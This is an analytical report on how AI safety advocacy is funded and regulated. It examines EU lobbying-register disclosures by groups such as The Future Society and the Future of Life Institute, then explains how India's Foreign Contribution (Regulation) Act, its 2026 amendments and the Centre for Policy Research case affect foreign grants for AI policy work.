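The Laidir Foundation is the easiest to trace. It belongs to Brian and Shauna Lonergan. Inside Philanthropy's *Brian and Shauna Lonergan* describes Brian as an energy trader in Seattle with an interest in effective altruism (EA) and an "exceptionally low profile". ImpactAlpha's *The Laidir Foundation* lists the foundation's concerns as including extreme poverty, housing, clean energy and the risks of advanced AI. The Lonergans fit the critics' picture of an EA donor, but their money comes from energy rather than Silicon Valley.

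The grant from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) can be traced mostly to Vitalik Buterin. Grants from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation are harder to trace because it manages money for many donors. A donor can put money into a donor-advised fund there, take the tax deduction immediately and recommend grants later. A recipient can truthfully name the foundation without revealing who recommended the grant.

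DALHAP, the largest contributor, is also the most obscure. Fairphone (2023), a Dutch company that makes repairable smartphones, names DALHAP among its existing shareholders, and PipeSeed's *DALHAP Investments* calls it an international impact investor, meaning one that looks for social benefit as well as profit. Neither source gives an owner or a country. The Future Society followed the naming rule here, but a reader still can't tell who paid for more than a third of its work, or whether that person is foreign to the EU. At least 59 percent of the budget came through American organisations, which is domestic money for a Boston charity.

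The register does show how fast the group grew. In 2021 the group spent $725,188, and its declared donors included the Silicon Valley Community Foundation (€101,592) and the Minderoo Foundation (€74,075), according to InfluenceWatch's *The Future Society*. Two years later its budget had roughly tripled, and the community foundation's contribution had nearly quadrupled.

The Future Society declared four lobbyists, equivalent to two full-time staff, and none of them had a pass to Parliament. LobbyFacts lists seven meetings with senior people at the Commission, but one from August 2022 appears twice, under two policy areas. Of the six separate meetings, five were about the AI Act or the AI Office and took place between October 2023 and June 2024. Four of those five were with the same adviser, Werner Stengg. That is decent access for two full-time posts, and three of the meetings took place in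 the two months before negotiators agreed on the Act. The register gives the subject of each meeting but not what The Future Society asked for.

### FLI in Brussels and Berlin

FLI left the field for lobbying costs blank for 2024, as the rules allow, but gave the figure elsewhere in its entry. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend* (2026) quotes FLI as putting its annual spending on EU advocacy at €446,619, including staff salaries and the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors. FLI declared six lobbyists, equivalent to 3.25 full-time posts.

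FLI's figure is more exact than what companies such as Google have to report, which for the same costs would be only a range of €400,000 to €499,999. The sum is less than 3 percent of the roughly $17 million that FLI spent worldwide that year. FLI didn't say how much went to Dentons, but the consultancy has to list its clients and the revenue from each in its own entry.

FLI also lobbies in Germany, which has a separate register for people who try to influence the Bundestag (the German parliament) or the federal government. Charities are not exempt from declaring lobbying costs there. In its German entry for 2024, FLI reported spending between €40,001 and €50,000 on 0.08 of a full-time post, or about four weeks of one person's work.

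The same entry lists about €20.3 million in donations to FLI for 2024, of which about €20.2 million was an unrestricted gift from the Lightcone Foundation. According to FLI's newest German entry, Lightcone gave about €38.5 million in 2025, again more than 99 percent of FLI's donations.

This can probably be reconciled with the Future of Life Institute's website, according to which FLI relies mainly on its endowment, did only "limited fundraising" in 2025 and received just $85,000 from individual and new donors in 2024. Without Lightcone's gift, the German total for 2024 is between €80,000 and €100,000, which is close to that $85,000. Most likely, then, Lightcone holds the endowment, and FLI has to report each transfer as a donation. If so, most of this money probably comes from Buterin's gift too. The German entry names only Lightcone, so the German register has the same problem with intermediaries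 as the EU register.

The Brussels rules would also require FLI to name a contributor as large as Lightcone. The German register adds FLI's lobbying costs and identifies the three people who lobby for it. It also includes FLI's audited accounts, which the Brussels rules don't require.

More usefully, the Lobbyregister requires FLI to state its aims. Its entry *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024) records that in June 2024 FLI wanted the AI Act to regulate general-purpose AI models. A year later, *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex* (2025) records a much more specific demand, that the EU's code of practice should require companies to have their models tested by qualified, independent outsiders. By February 2026, the only aim FLI listed was a treaty on autonomous weapons.

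In Brussels, by contrast, The Future Society could simply list the AI Act and the code of practice as files it was working on. Such a list doesn't show whether a group wants stricter or weaker rules. Demands as specific as FLI's in Berlin would help someone test a group's influence on a final EU text.

In the German data, FLI declared €0 in lobbying costs and 0.00 full-time posts for 2025, but it also named three lobbyists and described occasional events and meetings with politicians. Perhaps the lobbyists met nobody in Berlin that year, or met so few people that their time rounded down to zero. The €0 covers only German lobbying, so it doesn't show what FLI spent in Brussels.

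### The industry's €151 million

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl regularly add up the lobbying spending that the digital industry declares. Their October 2025 total was €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021 (Stieffatre, 2025, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*). It covers 733 companies and associations (TechCentral.ie, 2025), which employ 890 full-time lobbyists, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. Meta spent the most, at €10 million, followed by Microsoft and Apple at €7 million each (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*).

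FLI's €446,619 is 0.3 percent of the industry total, and Meta alone spends at least 22 times as much. But FLI spends more than twice the average for the 733 industry registrants, which is about €206,000. The industry spends more per lobbyist, about €170,000 for each full-time post compared with €137,000 at FLI.

At those rates, two full-time posts at The Future Society would cost between €275,000 and €340,000, or 14 to 17 percent of its budget. This is a guess, because The Future Society doesn't have to disclose the figure. It may not pay as much per lobbyist as FLI or the industry, as the estimate assumes.

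The Future Society's whole budget isn't comparable to Meta's €10 million. The budget also pays for a conference and for work outside Europe, whereas Meta's figure covers only its EU lobbying. There is also no total for AI safety groups to compare with the industry's, because the groups don't have to declare one.

The €151 million covers everything the digital industry lobbies on, including competition, telecoms and consumer law, and nobody has to disclose how much of it concerns AI. The totals also seem to use the bottom of each spending bracket. In 2026, for example, the two watchdogs listed Amazon at €9 million, although its bracket runs to €9,999,999, and Meta's bracket has no upper limit. The watchdogs consider their own 2026 total for big business "an underestimate", as Pisonero Hernández (2026) reported in *Tech giants top lobbying spending*.

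The register omits some of the industry's influence altogether. *The Lobby Network* (2021), by the watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argues that a wide network of think tanks amplifies the companies' message. A think tank that registers as non-commercial doesn't declare lobbying costs, whoever funds it. The exemption that applies to The Future Society would also apply to a think tank that depends on Google's money.

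LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) gives €73 million for the technology industry's lobbying spending. This newer, smaller figure covers only the 23 technology companies and associations that declare at least €1 million each, so it does not mean that the industry's spending has halved. Their spending has risen by 58 percent since 2020.

Still, none of this is enough to reverse the difference in scale. The Future Society's entire budget and FLI's declared lobbying costs together come to €2.4 million, or 1.6 percent of the industry's €151 million. Brussels has other AI safety groups, but matching the industry would take nearly 340 lobbying operations the size of FLI's. Access to officials is less lopsided than spending. NGOs of all kinds have had 16 percent of the meetings with commissioners' cabinets under the current Commission, down from 22 percent under the previous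 one, according to Table.Media figures cited by LobbyControl. Companies had 40 percent of the meetings in 2025, and business associations had another 29 percent.

### Donors, fellows and future officials

Some think tanks disclose more about their donors than the register requires. Friends of Europe, a Brussels think tank, says in its *List of organisations that contributed to the revenues* (2025) that it names the "ultimate funder" even when the money arrives through an intermediary. Google and the European Commission were in its top bracket for 2024, contributing €250,000 to €500,000 each.

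The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank that works on AI among other technologies, partly discloses who is behind its grants. CFG's *Our funding* lists a grant from DAFgiving360, which manages donor-advised funds, and notes that The LAD Climate Fund made it possible, but it lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation without naming a donor behind it. If the register required the name of the ultimate funder, readers would know who is behind DALHAP, at least where the recipient knows. But some donors give through donor-advised funds to stay anonymous, so a think tank might have to choose between the grant and its registration.

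Fellowships are a larger gap because the register's rules cover attempts to influence a decision, and paying for someone's training or first job in policy is not obviously one. Donors spend heavily on it. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists, among others, four grants totalling $4.4 million to the British research organisation of that name (GovAI) between November 2024 and February 2025. GovAI received another $2.8 million in June 2025, partly to develop a "talent pipeline" for people who want to enter the field, according to Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025). If GovAI lobbied in Brussels, it would almost certainly have to name a donor of that size, but it would not have to disclose which fellows the money supported or where they went to work afterwards.

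The register omits payments below €10,000. The European Policy Centre, one of the best-known Brussels think tanks, chose to disclose one such payment. Its *Contributions to projects above 3000 € in 2024* includes €3,114 from the Talos Network, which runs a fellowship for people who want careers in European AI policy. The Centre doesn't say what the money was for. But if a fellowship pays a researcher directly, the think tank that hosts the researcher may receive hardly any money and still gain a member of staff.

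The register also does a poor job of tracking people who move into the institutions. Under its code of conduct, registrants who hire former EU officials must take account of the officials' confidentiality duties, but the code has no rule for people who move the other way, such as from an advocacy group to the AI Office. The register names each registrant's legally responsible person, its head of EU relations and anyone with a pass to Parliament, but gives only a number for its other lobbyists. It therefore can't be used to support or refute the complaint in MLex about effective altruists among AI Office staff. Nobody could test that complaint unless the Commission published its officials' past employers and grants.

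Finally, all of this information is self-reported. LobbyControl calls the register "riddled with inaccurate data" and says that the institutions employ too few people to verify it. Among the 189 companies and associations that declared at least €1 million, the watchdogs judged at least 16 figures implausibly high, or about one in twelve, though errors by the biggest declared spenders should be easy to spot. LobbyControl wants a legally binding register with real penalties for false data. For charities, an easier improvement would be to ask for audited accounts, as Germany does, so that readers could check The Future Society's declared €1,990,992 against them.

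## How does India's FCRA control foreign grants?

Under India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA), anyone who accepts a foreign grant without government approval risks up to five years in prison. The Act also affects how a group spends the grant, which states it works in, which bank it uses and who can sit on its board.

Parliament passed the first FCRA in 1976, out of concern that foreign countries were paying Indian politicians, parties and newspapers. It replaced that law in 2010 and tightened the new one in 2020.

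### What counts as foreign money?

Under the current text of India Code's *The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, 2010* (2010), a "foreign source" includes foreign governments, companies, trusts, foundations and citizens. It also includes international agencies, except the United Nations, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and any others the government exempts. Individuals are classified by citizenship rather than residence, so an Indian citizen working in California isn't a foreign source, but a colleague from Mumbai who has become an American citizen is.

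A "foreign contribution" is a donation or transfer of money, securities or goods from one of these sources, either directly or through any number of intermediaries. If an American foundation gives money to an Indian businessman and he gives it to a think tank, the think tank has received a foreign contribution. Interest on the money also counts.

The FCRA is more lenient with companies. An Indian company used to count as a foreign source if foreigners held more than half of its share capital. In 2016 Parliament exempted companies that stay within India's limits on foreign investment, and in 2018 it backdated the exemption to 1976. According to The Leaflet, an Indian legal news site, these changes retrospectively legalised foreign donations to political parties. An Indian company with American owners may therefore be able to fund a think tank without FCRA approval, while an American charity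 can't. But another clause still treats subsidiaries of foreign companies as foreign.

### Grants and fees

The FCRA doesn't apply to fees, or to payments for goods and services provided in the ordinary course of business. The Act gives the example of fees that Indian colleges charge foreign students.

If a British institute pays a consultancy in Bengaluru $20,000 to survey Indian companies about AI safety, the payment is a fee and the consultancy needs no approval. A $20,000 grant from the same institute to support a charitable trust's work on AI governance is a foreign contribution.

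When a foreign foundation pays a charity for contract research, it is unclear whether the payment counts as a donation. Contract research is the ordinary business of a consultancy, but this is harder to argue for a trust that is normally funded by grants. The Act doesn't define "ordinary course of business", so officials could decide that the contract was really a donation. A careful group would presumably want a specific piece of work, a market price and a record of similar contracts, although the Act doesn't mention any of these as a test.

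### Who can never take it?

Some people and organisations can't accept foreign contributions at all:

- election candidates, members of legislatures (including town and village councils), political parties and their office-bearers
- judges, public servants and employees of state-owned bodies
- newspaper owners, editors, correspondents, columnists and cartoonists
- organisations that produce or broadcast news or current affairs
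- organisations that the government has declared to be "of a political nature"

The ban has exceptions for salaries, ordinary business payments, gifts from relatives, and scholarships or stipends. A separate section on hospitality requires legislators, judges and government employees to get permission before accepting foreign-paid travel or accommodation on a trip abroad. A foreign foundation therefore couldn't fly an Indian official to an AI safety conference in London unless the official got permission first.

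The last item on the list, organisations of a political nature, is the most worrying for a policy group. The government can apply this label because of an organisation's activities, ideology, programme or ties to a political party, after giving it notice and thirty days to respond. Rules issued in 2011 set out the grounds. One covered groups of farmers, workers, students or young people that promoted their "political interests", and another covered any organisation that habitually used strikes, road blockades or similar protests for public causes.

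The Indian Social Action Forum, a group that campaigns against globalisation and religious sectarianism, argued that these grounds were too vague. In *Indian Social Action Forum (INSAF) v. Union of India* (2020), the Supreme Court of India upheld the government's power to apply the label but limited both grounds to groups involved in "active politics or party politics". The judges considered strikes and similar protests legitimate forms of dissent, for which a group shouldn't lose its foreign funding.

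After the INSAF ruling, a think tank should be able to publish a paper in favour of an AI law, or march for one, without being classed as an organisation of a political nature. But the judges also held that an organisation isn't a citizen, so it can't claim the constitutional freedoms of speech and association unless one of its members joins the case. The government can also refuse an application without classing the applicant as political, because the Act gives it much broader grounds.

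### Registration or prior permission

A group that isn't on the prohibited list can either register to take foreign money or ask for "prior permission" for one grant. Registration is open only to organisations that have operated for at least three years, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act* (2026), a Q&A from the government's press office. A new AI safety group would therefore need prior permission for any foreign grant in at least its first three years.

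| | Registration | Prior permission |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | At least three years of operation | None, but it needs a "reasonable project" |
| Donors | Any foreign source, unless the government restricts it | One named source |
| Duration | Five years, renewable | Limited to the approved purpose or amount |
| Later instalments | No separate approval | A new application and a field inquiry each time |

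Either way, the applicant must have a definite cultural, economic, educational, religious or social programme. The government then considers whether the money is likely to harm, among other things, India's sovereignty, the public interest, friendly relations with other countries or the state's "security, strategic, scientific or economic interest". These terms are broad enough that an official who thought strict safety rules would hold back Indian AI companies could treat a grant for advocating such rules as a threat to the country's economic interest.

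The government should "ordinarily" decide on an application within ninety days. If it doesn't, it has to explain the delay, but the applicant doesn't get automatic approval. It must also give reasons for a refusal, except where India's freedom-of-information law would let it withhold them.

Even a registered group needs prior permission to accept money from any foreign source the government has named. The government can also require prior permission for particular purposes, areas or kinds of recipient.

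### Renewal, suspension and cancellation

A registered group must renew its certificate every five years, in the six months before it expires. The government can then investigate the group again and refuse renewal for any breach of the Act or its rules.

The government can also suspend a group's certificate for 180 days while it considers cancellation, and then for up to another 180. During that time, the group can't receive foreign money without special approval, and it needs approval to spend what it already has. For a think tank with one large foreign funder, a suspension of nearly a year could be as damaging as cancellation.

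The grounds for cancellation include a false statement in the application, any breach of the Act, and two years without "reasonable activity". The government can also cancel a certificate if it considers this necessary in the public interest. It must give the group a hearing before cancelling. A group that loses its certificate can't apply again for three years, but it can appeal to a High Court within sixty days.

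### The 2020 amendments

In September 2020 Parliament made the law considerably stricter. It did so within days of receiving the bill and without consulting the organisations concerned, according to ICNL's *India's FCRA Supreme Court Judgment and the Freedom of Association*. (ICNL is the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, based in Washington.)

One amendment stopped recipients from passing on foreign grants. Before that, a registered organisation could give part of a grant to another registered organisation, or to an unregistered one with the government's approval. For example, a large Indian foundation could take $1 million from abroad and divide it among twenty small groups that had no staff to deal with foreign donors. Now each group needs its own registration or prior permission to receive foreign money.

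Another amendment cut the share of foreign money that a group can spend on administration from 50 to 20 percent, unless the government approves more. The limit applies to combined spending on management salaries and travel, rent, utilities, accounting and legal costs, according to Human Rights Watch's *India* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and six other organisations. Counting management salaries as administration is awkward for a small think tank, where the director may also be the main researcher.

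The third big change requires all foreign contributions to arrive in an account at one branch of the State Bank of India in New Delhi, even if the recipient is in Chennai. The recipient can then move the money to accounts elsewhere. Parliament also let the government demand the Aadhaar number (India's biometric identity number) of every office-bearer.

Several charities challenged these changes, including one that had built nine schools in the slums of Vijayawada. In *Noel Harper and Others v. Union of India and Another* (2022), the Supreme Court of India rejected almost all of their arguments. It held that nobody has a "vested right" to accept foreign donations and that Parliament could ban them altogether. In its view, foreign donations can influence a country's politics and should be kept to a minimum. The court added that "there is no dearth of donors within our country", but it gave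 no figures, and donors willing to pay for a school may have no interest in funding AI policy work.

The government defended the ban on passing on grants by arguing that chains of transfers made money hard to trace and used it up on overheads. Under the old limit, three organisations in a row could each keep 50 percent for administration, leaving 12.5 percent of the grant for the work. The new 20 percent limit would leave about 51 percent after the same three steps, so it already dealt with much of the waste. The charities also objected that recipients in such a chain had to be registered and file accounts themselves. The judges replied that Parliament was entitled to choose the stricter rule.

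Under the judgment, a recipient that hires someone to help with its own project is using the money, not transferring it. A think tank can pay a polling company to run a survey or an outside researcher to write a chapter, but it can't give a smaller charity a grant to spend as it likes. The judges also allowed Indian office-bearers to identify themselves with a passport instead of an Aadhaar number.

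In *Freedom of Association and India's FCRA* (2022), ICNL objected that the judges had upheld the amendments without interpreting the right to form associations. The judges did mention that right, but mainly to say that a group can still exist and raise money in India, which is little help to a group whose only willing donors are abroad.

### The Rules of June 2026

The government tightened the system again on 22 June 2026, this time without going through Parliament. The changes are in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026), which took effect the same day.

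**Permitted activities.** Previously, a group only had to say which of five broad fields it worked in. It must now choose from a list of 105 activities: 16 religious, 18 cultural, 19 economic, 22 educational and 30 social. They range from idol-making to blood banks. Registered groups have until 21 June 2027 to tell the government which ones they want to keep.

Human Rights Watch and its co-signatories say the list effectively excludes policy research, campaigning and human rights advocacy. They are wrong about policy research, or at least too sweeping, because the educational section includes "research institutions, think-tanks, innovation labs, and academic chairs". Their concern about campaigning is better founded, since no item on the list mentions lobbying or advocacy, and courses on constitutional rights must be "strictly non-political in nature". An AI policy group could probably register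 as a think tank, but the Rules don't specify how much lobbying a think tank can do.

The certificate also names the states where a group can work. A think tank in Delhi that wants to train officials in Bengaluru needs Karnataka on its certificate too. Adding a state or activity costs only 300 rupees (about $3), but the government can investigate and reject any addition, and it has no deadline for deciding. The Rules don't specify which state an online course takes place in. Groups must spend foreign grants entirely on activities in India, which seems to rule out using them to hold an event at a summit abroad.

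To show "reasonable activity", a group must have spent at least Rs 10 lakh (1 million rupees, or roughly $10,000) of foreign money over the previous two financial years. If it hasn't, it could lose its FCRA certificate or fail to renew it. The test doesn't apply to a first registration. The Press Information Bureau describes the test as a way to remove dormant organisations.

The threshold is low compared with the roughly Rs 1.4 crore (14 million rupees) that the average registered group received in 2024–25. But work that a group pays for with Indian money doesn't count toward it. A busy think tank with a $3,000 foreign grant each year would fall short, and the easiest way for it to qualify would be to raise more money abroad. The rule thus encourages foreign fundraising, even though the Supreme Court has said the law exists partly to discourage foreign donations.

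In its annual return, an organisation must now list every publication by the organisation or its "key functionaries", including newspaper articles, with the date, title, place of publication and a short description of each. The form does not exempt what people write in their own time, so a trustee's newspaper article on AI would apparently have to be listed.

A note on the same form reminds groups that they can't produce or broadcast "any news or current affairs related matters" through mass communication, a ban already in the Act. It isn't clear how to separate research from current affairs, and a regular newsletter on AI regulation, like the one the Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes, could easily count as current affairs. ICNL's *India's FCRA Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) advises groups to avoid political commentary too, which is sensible but goes beyond the note's wording. ICNL also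 says that key functionaries have to disclose their own social media accounts, but the form asks only for the organisation's.

If money comes through a donor-advised fund or another "intermediary remittance vehicle", the recipient must give the ultimate donor's name, address and email. The EU register has no such requirement. India's rules don't define the term, so it is unclear whether it covers a grantmaker such as Coefficient Giving, which mostly spends one couple's fortune.

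An organisation with foreign key functionaries, other than people of Indian origin, will ordinarily not qualify for registration or prior permission, though the government can make exceptions. Key functionaries include directors, trustees and anyone else who controls the organisation or is responsible for managing it. ICNL warns that a foreign donor with the right to approve parts of a project might count as one. That would be a strained reading of an ordinary grant agreement, but a funder that wants a board seat should take the warning seriously.

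Under prior permission, a group must spend 75 percent of one instalment before it can receive the next. It also needs an accountant's certificate, and officials must carry out a field inquiry into the spending. If a donor has promised $90,000 in three equal instalments, the group must spend $22,500 of the first $30,000 and then operate on the remaining $7,500 until the inquiry is over. The Rules set no time limit for the inquiry.

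The government may not have had the power to do all this without Parliament. Sriram (2026), in *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Rules, 2026*, an analysis for the Indian research institute PRS Legislative Research, notes that rules can carry out an Act but can't change its scope. The Act lists five fields and mentions neither 105 activities nor restrictions by state. Sriram also questions whether rules should define "key functionary" and "reasonable activity", since a group's right to foreign money can depend on them. The limit on foreigners seems open to the same objection, because the Act lets foreign office-bearers identify themselves with a passport, so Parliament evidently expected some groups to have them.

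### The 2026 Bill

The government had already introduced a bill on 25 March 2026 to amend the Act itself. The bill mainly deals with what happens to the property of groups that lose their registration.

Today, when the government cancels a group's certificate or the group surrenders it, the group's foreign money and anything bought with it pass to the state government. The group gets them back if it registers again, however long that takes. The Press Information Bureau says that state governments have struggled to look after this property and can't be expected to keep it indefinitely.

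Under the Bill, a new Designated Authority would provisionally take over the money and property. It would return everything if the group regained its registration within a set period. Otherwise, the property would belong to the Authority permanently. The Authority could then, for example, transfer a school to the education department, or sell the property and pay the proceeds into the national treasury. Places of worship would keep their religious character.

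The Bill would also apply this procedure to groups whose certificates expire. ICNL's *India's FCRA Amendment Bill 2026* (2026) notes that a certificate could expire because of an administrative delay, which is a serious problem when the government controls how long renewal takes. ICNL also worries that if a group paid for a building partly with Indian donations, the Authority might take the whole building.

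The government and ICNL disagree about the right of appeal. According to the Press Information Bureau, a group could ask for a review of any of the Authority's orders and then appeal to a district judge. ICNL says these appeals wouldn't cover the initial takeover. Both may be right, because the takeover would follow automatically from the loss of registration, without an order from the Authority. The group would have to challenge the cancellation or the refusal to renew instead.

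Schools and hospitals have the most to lose, and religious minorities that run them have been among the Bill's strongest opponents. A typical AI think tank has few physical assets, but it could lose its unspent grants. ICNL expects foreign donors to shift their funding from buildings to staff and short projects, which is how most of them already fund policy research.

The Bill would also reduce the maximum prison sentence from five years to one, but it would make directors, trustees and other key functionaries liable for an organisation's offences unless they could show that they didn't know about them. State authorities would need the central government's approval before investigating a possible breach.

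The Bill isn't law yet. Parliament referred it to a joint committee on 12 August 2026. On 6 December the law minister, Arjun Ram Meghwal, said the lower house would debate it once the committee had finished, according to The New Indian Express's *Lok Sabha will debate FCRA amendment Bill after JPC report* (2026). The 31-member committee, led by a member of the governing BJP, was likely to report during the winter session.

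### The government's case and its critics

The government defends the FCRA on grounds of sovereignty and transparency. It argues that foreign money can influence elections and public policy, so the state needs to know who sends it, who receives it and how they use it. The Press Information Bureau points out that around 16,200 associations received Rs 22,963 crore (about $2.3 billion) in 2024–25, which suggests that the law does not amount to a ban. It adds that registered associations make up less than 1 percent of India's NGOs.

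The Bureau also calls the FCRA a "registration and disclosure regime" and compares it with laws on foreign influence in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. This is the weakest part of its defence. As the Supreme Court of India explained in 2022, Parliament in 1976 considered banning foreign donations, requiring permission for them, or merely requiring recipients to report them, and it chose to require permission. The foreign laws mostly require people to register or report, though the Bureau acknowledges that their design varies.

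Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and their co-signatories argue that the right to form an association includes the right to seek money for it, at home or abroad. Under international law, a government can restrict that right only by a precise rule that is necessary for a legitimate aim, such as national security, and proportionate to it. The groups think the terms "national interest" and "political" are too vague to meet this standard. They want the government to withdraw the 2026 Rules and stop using the FCRA against its critics.

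India has also justified its restrictions as a defence against terrorist financing. But the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards in this area, rated India only "partially compliant" on non-profits in 2024. According to ICNL, the assessors criticised India for restricting every foreign-funded group instead of concentrating on those at real risk. India had labelled 7,500 non-profits "high risk" but couldn't show that the label reflected a risk of terrorist financing rather than general financial irregularities.

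The government has cancelled about 22,000 registrations, a figure both sides cite, and about 15,000 more have expired. The Press Information Bureau and Human Rights Watch say the cancellations took place over the last decade, but ICNL's "since 2010" is probably closer, because the government told Parliament in 2020 that it had cancelled more than 19,000 registrations between 2011 and 2019. If that is correct, only about 3,000 cancellations have come since then, and most of the 22,000 came before the stricter amendments.

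The total of 22,000 cancellations is weaker evidence than either side suggests. In 2020 the government attributed the cancellations largely to missing annual returns and poor accounts, and it mentioned criminal investigations into only "dozens" of organisations. Many of the groups may simply have stopped filing returns, so the total doesn't measure either fraud or attacks on dissent. Critics have better evidence in the well-known organisations that have lost their registration, including Oxfam India and the think tank Centre for Policy Research.

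The number of groups that can still receive foreign money may be more informative. It fell by more than a third, from 22,762 at the end of 2021 to about 14,500 in mid-2026. Yet the amount of foreign money has grown. The charities in the 2022 case put foreign contributions at Rs 16,343 crore in 2018–19, and the official figure for 2024–25 is 40 percent higher, before adjusting for inflation.

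## What does the FCRA mean for AI policy work in India?

An American foundation can legally pay an Indian non-profit to study rules for advanced AI. The FCRA doesn't mention AI, and the government's list of permitted activities includes think tanks. The non-profit takes a bigger legal risk when it publishes its findings or presses officials to act on them. The evidence for that risk is about groups that work on coal mining, human rights and journalism, so applying it to AI safety groups is an extrapolation.

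### A grant of Rs 50 lakh

Suppose a US foundation offers a non-profit in Bengaluru Rs 50 lakh (5 million rupees, or roughly $50,000) to write a report on rules for advanced AI and hold a series of meetings with officials. A US donor would not be unusual, since US foundations gave more than $1.2 billion to India between 2020 and 2023, according to the Council on Foundations' *2026 Amendments to India's Foreign Contribution Regulation Act (FCRA)* (2026).

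The group would first have to find its work among the 105 activities that the Ministry of Home Affairs listed in June 2026. None of them mentions AI, public policy or lobbying. Most of the references to technology are about teaching or providing it, as in coding courses, digital literacy and smart classrooms. The items on disasters cover floods, cyclones, earthquakes and pandemics, so they are a poor fit for work on AI catastrophes.

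The educational item for think tanks and research institutions fits AI policy work best. It describes types of organisation rather than subjects, so a think tank should be as free to study AI as any other subject. A separate item that includes "academic fellowships" might cover a training programme for AI policy researchers.

A registered non-profit could accept the grant without asking the government, provided that its certificate covers think tanks and the places where it would meet officials, and that the government has not restricted the foundation offering the grant.

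If this were the group's only foreign income that year, the 20 percent cap would let it spend Rs 10 lakh on administration. If rent took Rs 4.8 lakh and accountants and lawyers Rs 2 lakh, Rs 3.2 lakh would be left for the director's management salary, or about Rs 27,000 ($270) a month. The other Rs 40 lakh could pay for researchers, a survey and the meetings. If the director wrote half the report, timesheets would help show which part of the salary paid for research.

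The FCRA doesn't forbid meetings with officials, but the group shouldn't pay the officials who attend, because public servants generally can't accept foreign contributions. The meetings may or may not count as think-tank work. Think tanks ordinarily present research to ministries, but an official could argue that repeated meetings to demand a new law are lobbying, which isn't on the list. The group would be safer if the grant agreement described the meetings as a way to share the report's findings.

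Publishing the report makes the FCRA's ban on news and current affairs relevant. Verma and Ravichander write in *A refined FCRA can enable India's knowledge economy* that rules from May 2025 require groups that publish to swear in a notarised affidavit that they produce neither. Groups that have registered a publication with the Registrar of Newspapers need a certificate that it is "Not a Newspaper". A long technical report should be fairly safe from the ban.

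The non-profit couldn't pass part of its grant to a university, but it could probably pay a department a fee for a defined piece of work. The foundation could also fund the university directly if the university had its own approval or an exemption. For example, the Centre for Brain Research's *Foreign Contributions Received from 1st January 2025 to 31st March 2025* (2025) lists about Rs 15 lakh from a New York foundation for a study of electrical brain stimulation. Officials might look harder at a university project on AI regulation than at one on neuroscience.

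**A group without registration** would need prior permission for the grant. Even if the government decided within the usual ninety days, a public consultation on AI rules could easily have closed by then.

A grant of this size might well arrive in one payment. But if it came in two instalments of Rs 25 lakh, the 75 percent rule would leave the group with Rs 6.25 lakh to cover its expenses while it waited for officials to inspect its work. The application form asks for the location of each activity, bank statements and any photographs of the activities. These requirements are easier to meet for a group that builds schools than for one that has spent six months reading and interviewing people.

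If a research company sold the foundation the same report for Rs 50 lakh, the money would be a fee, so neither the list of activities nor the 20 percent cap would apply. The company would have to be a real business that normally sells such work, since one set up by a charity's trustees just to receive the money would look like a way to evade the FCRA. Its meetings with officials would look worse politically, because it would be lobbying for a paying foreign client.

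### The Centre for Policy Research

The Centre for Policy Research (CPR) in New Delhi is the best-documented example of what happens to a think tank that loses its foreign funding. It was founded in 1973. Many people considered it centrist, and it worked closely with ministries and state governments.

Tax officials inspected CPR's office on 7 September 2022 and sent CPR a 33-page notice in December. *Layoffs, pay cuts* (Rajpurohit, 2023) describes the notice, which concerned a programme on environmental law. An organisation called Namati had given CPR Rs 11.55 crore (about $1.2 million) for the programme over five years. The tax department claimed that the programme's real purpose was to file lawsuits and complaints. It also claimed that CPR employees had taken part in a movement against coal mining in the Hasdeo area of Chhattisgarh, where the Adani group has coal blocks.

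The home ministry suspended CPR's registration on 27 February 2023 for what it called a "prima facie violation" of the FCRA, as The Hindu reported. It later extended the suspension by another 180 days, and in January 2024 it cancelled the registration. Unnamed sources gave the grounds in an agency report, ThePrint's *MHA cancels FCRA registration of Centre for Policy Research*:

- CPR had passed foreign donations to an unregistered group to fund protests and court cases against coal mines and other projects.
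- It had paid paralegals to bring cases, although it had registered for educational work.
- It had concealed facts and used foreign money to harm India's economic interests.
- It had produced "current affairs programmes".

CPR called the decision "incomprehensible and disproportionate" and said it had complied fully with the law. It objected in particular to the ministry's treatment of policy reports on CPR's website as current affairs programming.

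The current affairs charge should worry AI policy groups most. The sources cited an overview of a 2021 law on air quality and a publication titled "Policy challenges for the new Government". If those count as current affairs, it is hard to see what a think tank could safely publish about a law. A report on how India should regulate advanced AI would be much the same kind of publication.

The charge of passing on money is more serious, because Parliament banned such transfers in 2020. CPR's partner in Chhattisgarh told Rajpurohit that it had a consultancy agreement with CPR, and a genuine consultancy fee might have been lawful. A member of CPR's board pointed out that no public-interest lawsuit carried CPR's name, but this doesn't fully answer the allegation that CPR had paid other people to go to court.

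### What the suspension did to CPR

The suspension cut CPR's income by 75 percent. By July 2023 around 180 of its nearly 240 staff had left, according to Rajpurohit's sources, and those who remained were on three-month contracts. Some senior researchers took a 50 percent pay cut and others worked unpaid. Scroll's *CPR says its operations have come to a 'grinding halt'* reports that CPR gave the Delhi High Court a lower figure of 83 departures. The two counts may cover different kinds of staff, but even 83 people would be about a third of the workforce.

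CPR couldn't freely spend the foreign money it already had, either. One researcher's programme stopped because it couldn't use its Gates Foundation grant. CPR asked the ministry for permission to use a quarter of its unspent funds and was still waiting for an answer in July. The Delhi High Court eventually allowed CPR to use that money, according to Bar and Bench's *FCRA license suspension*.

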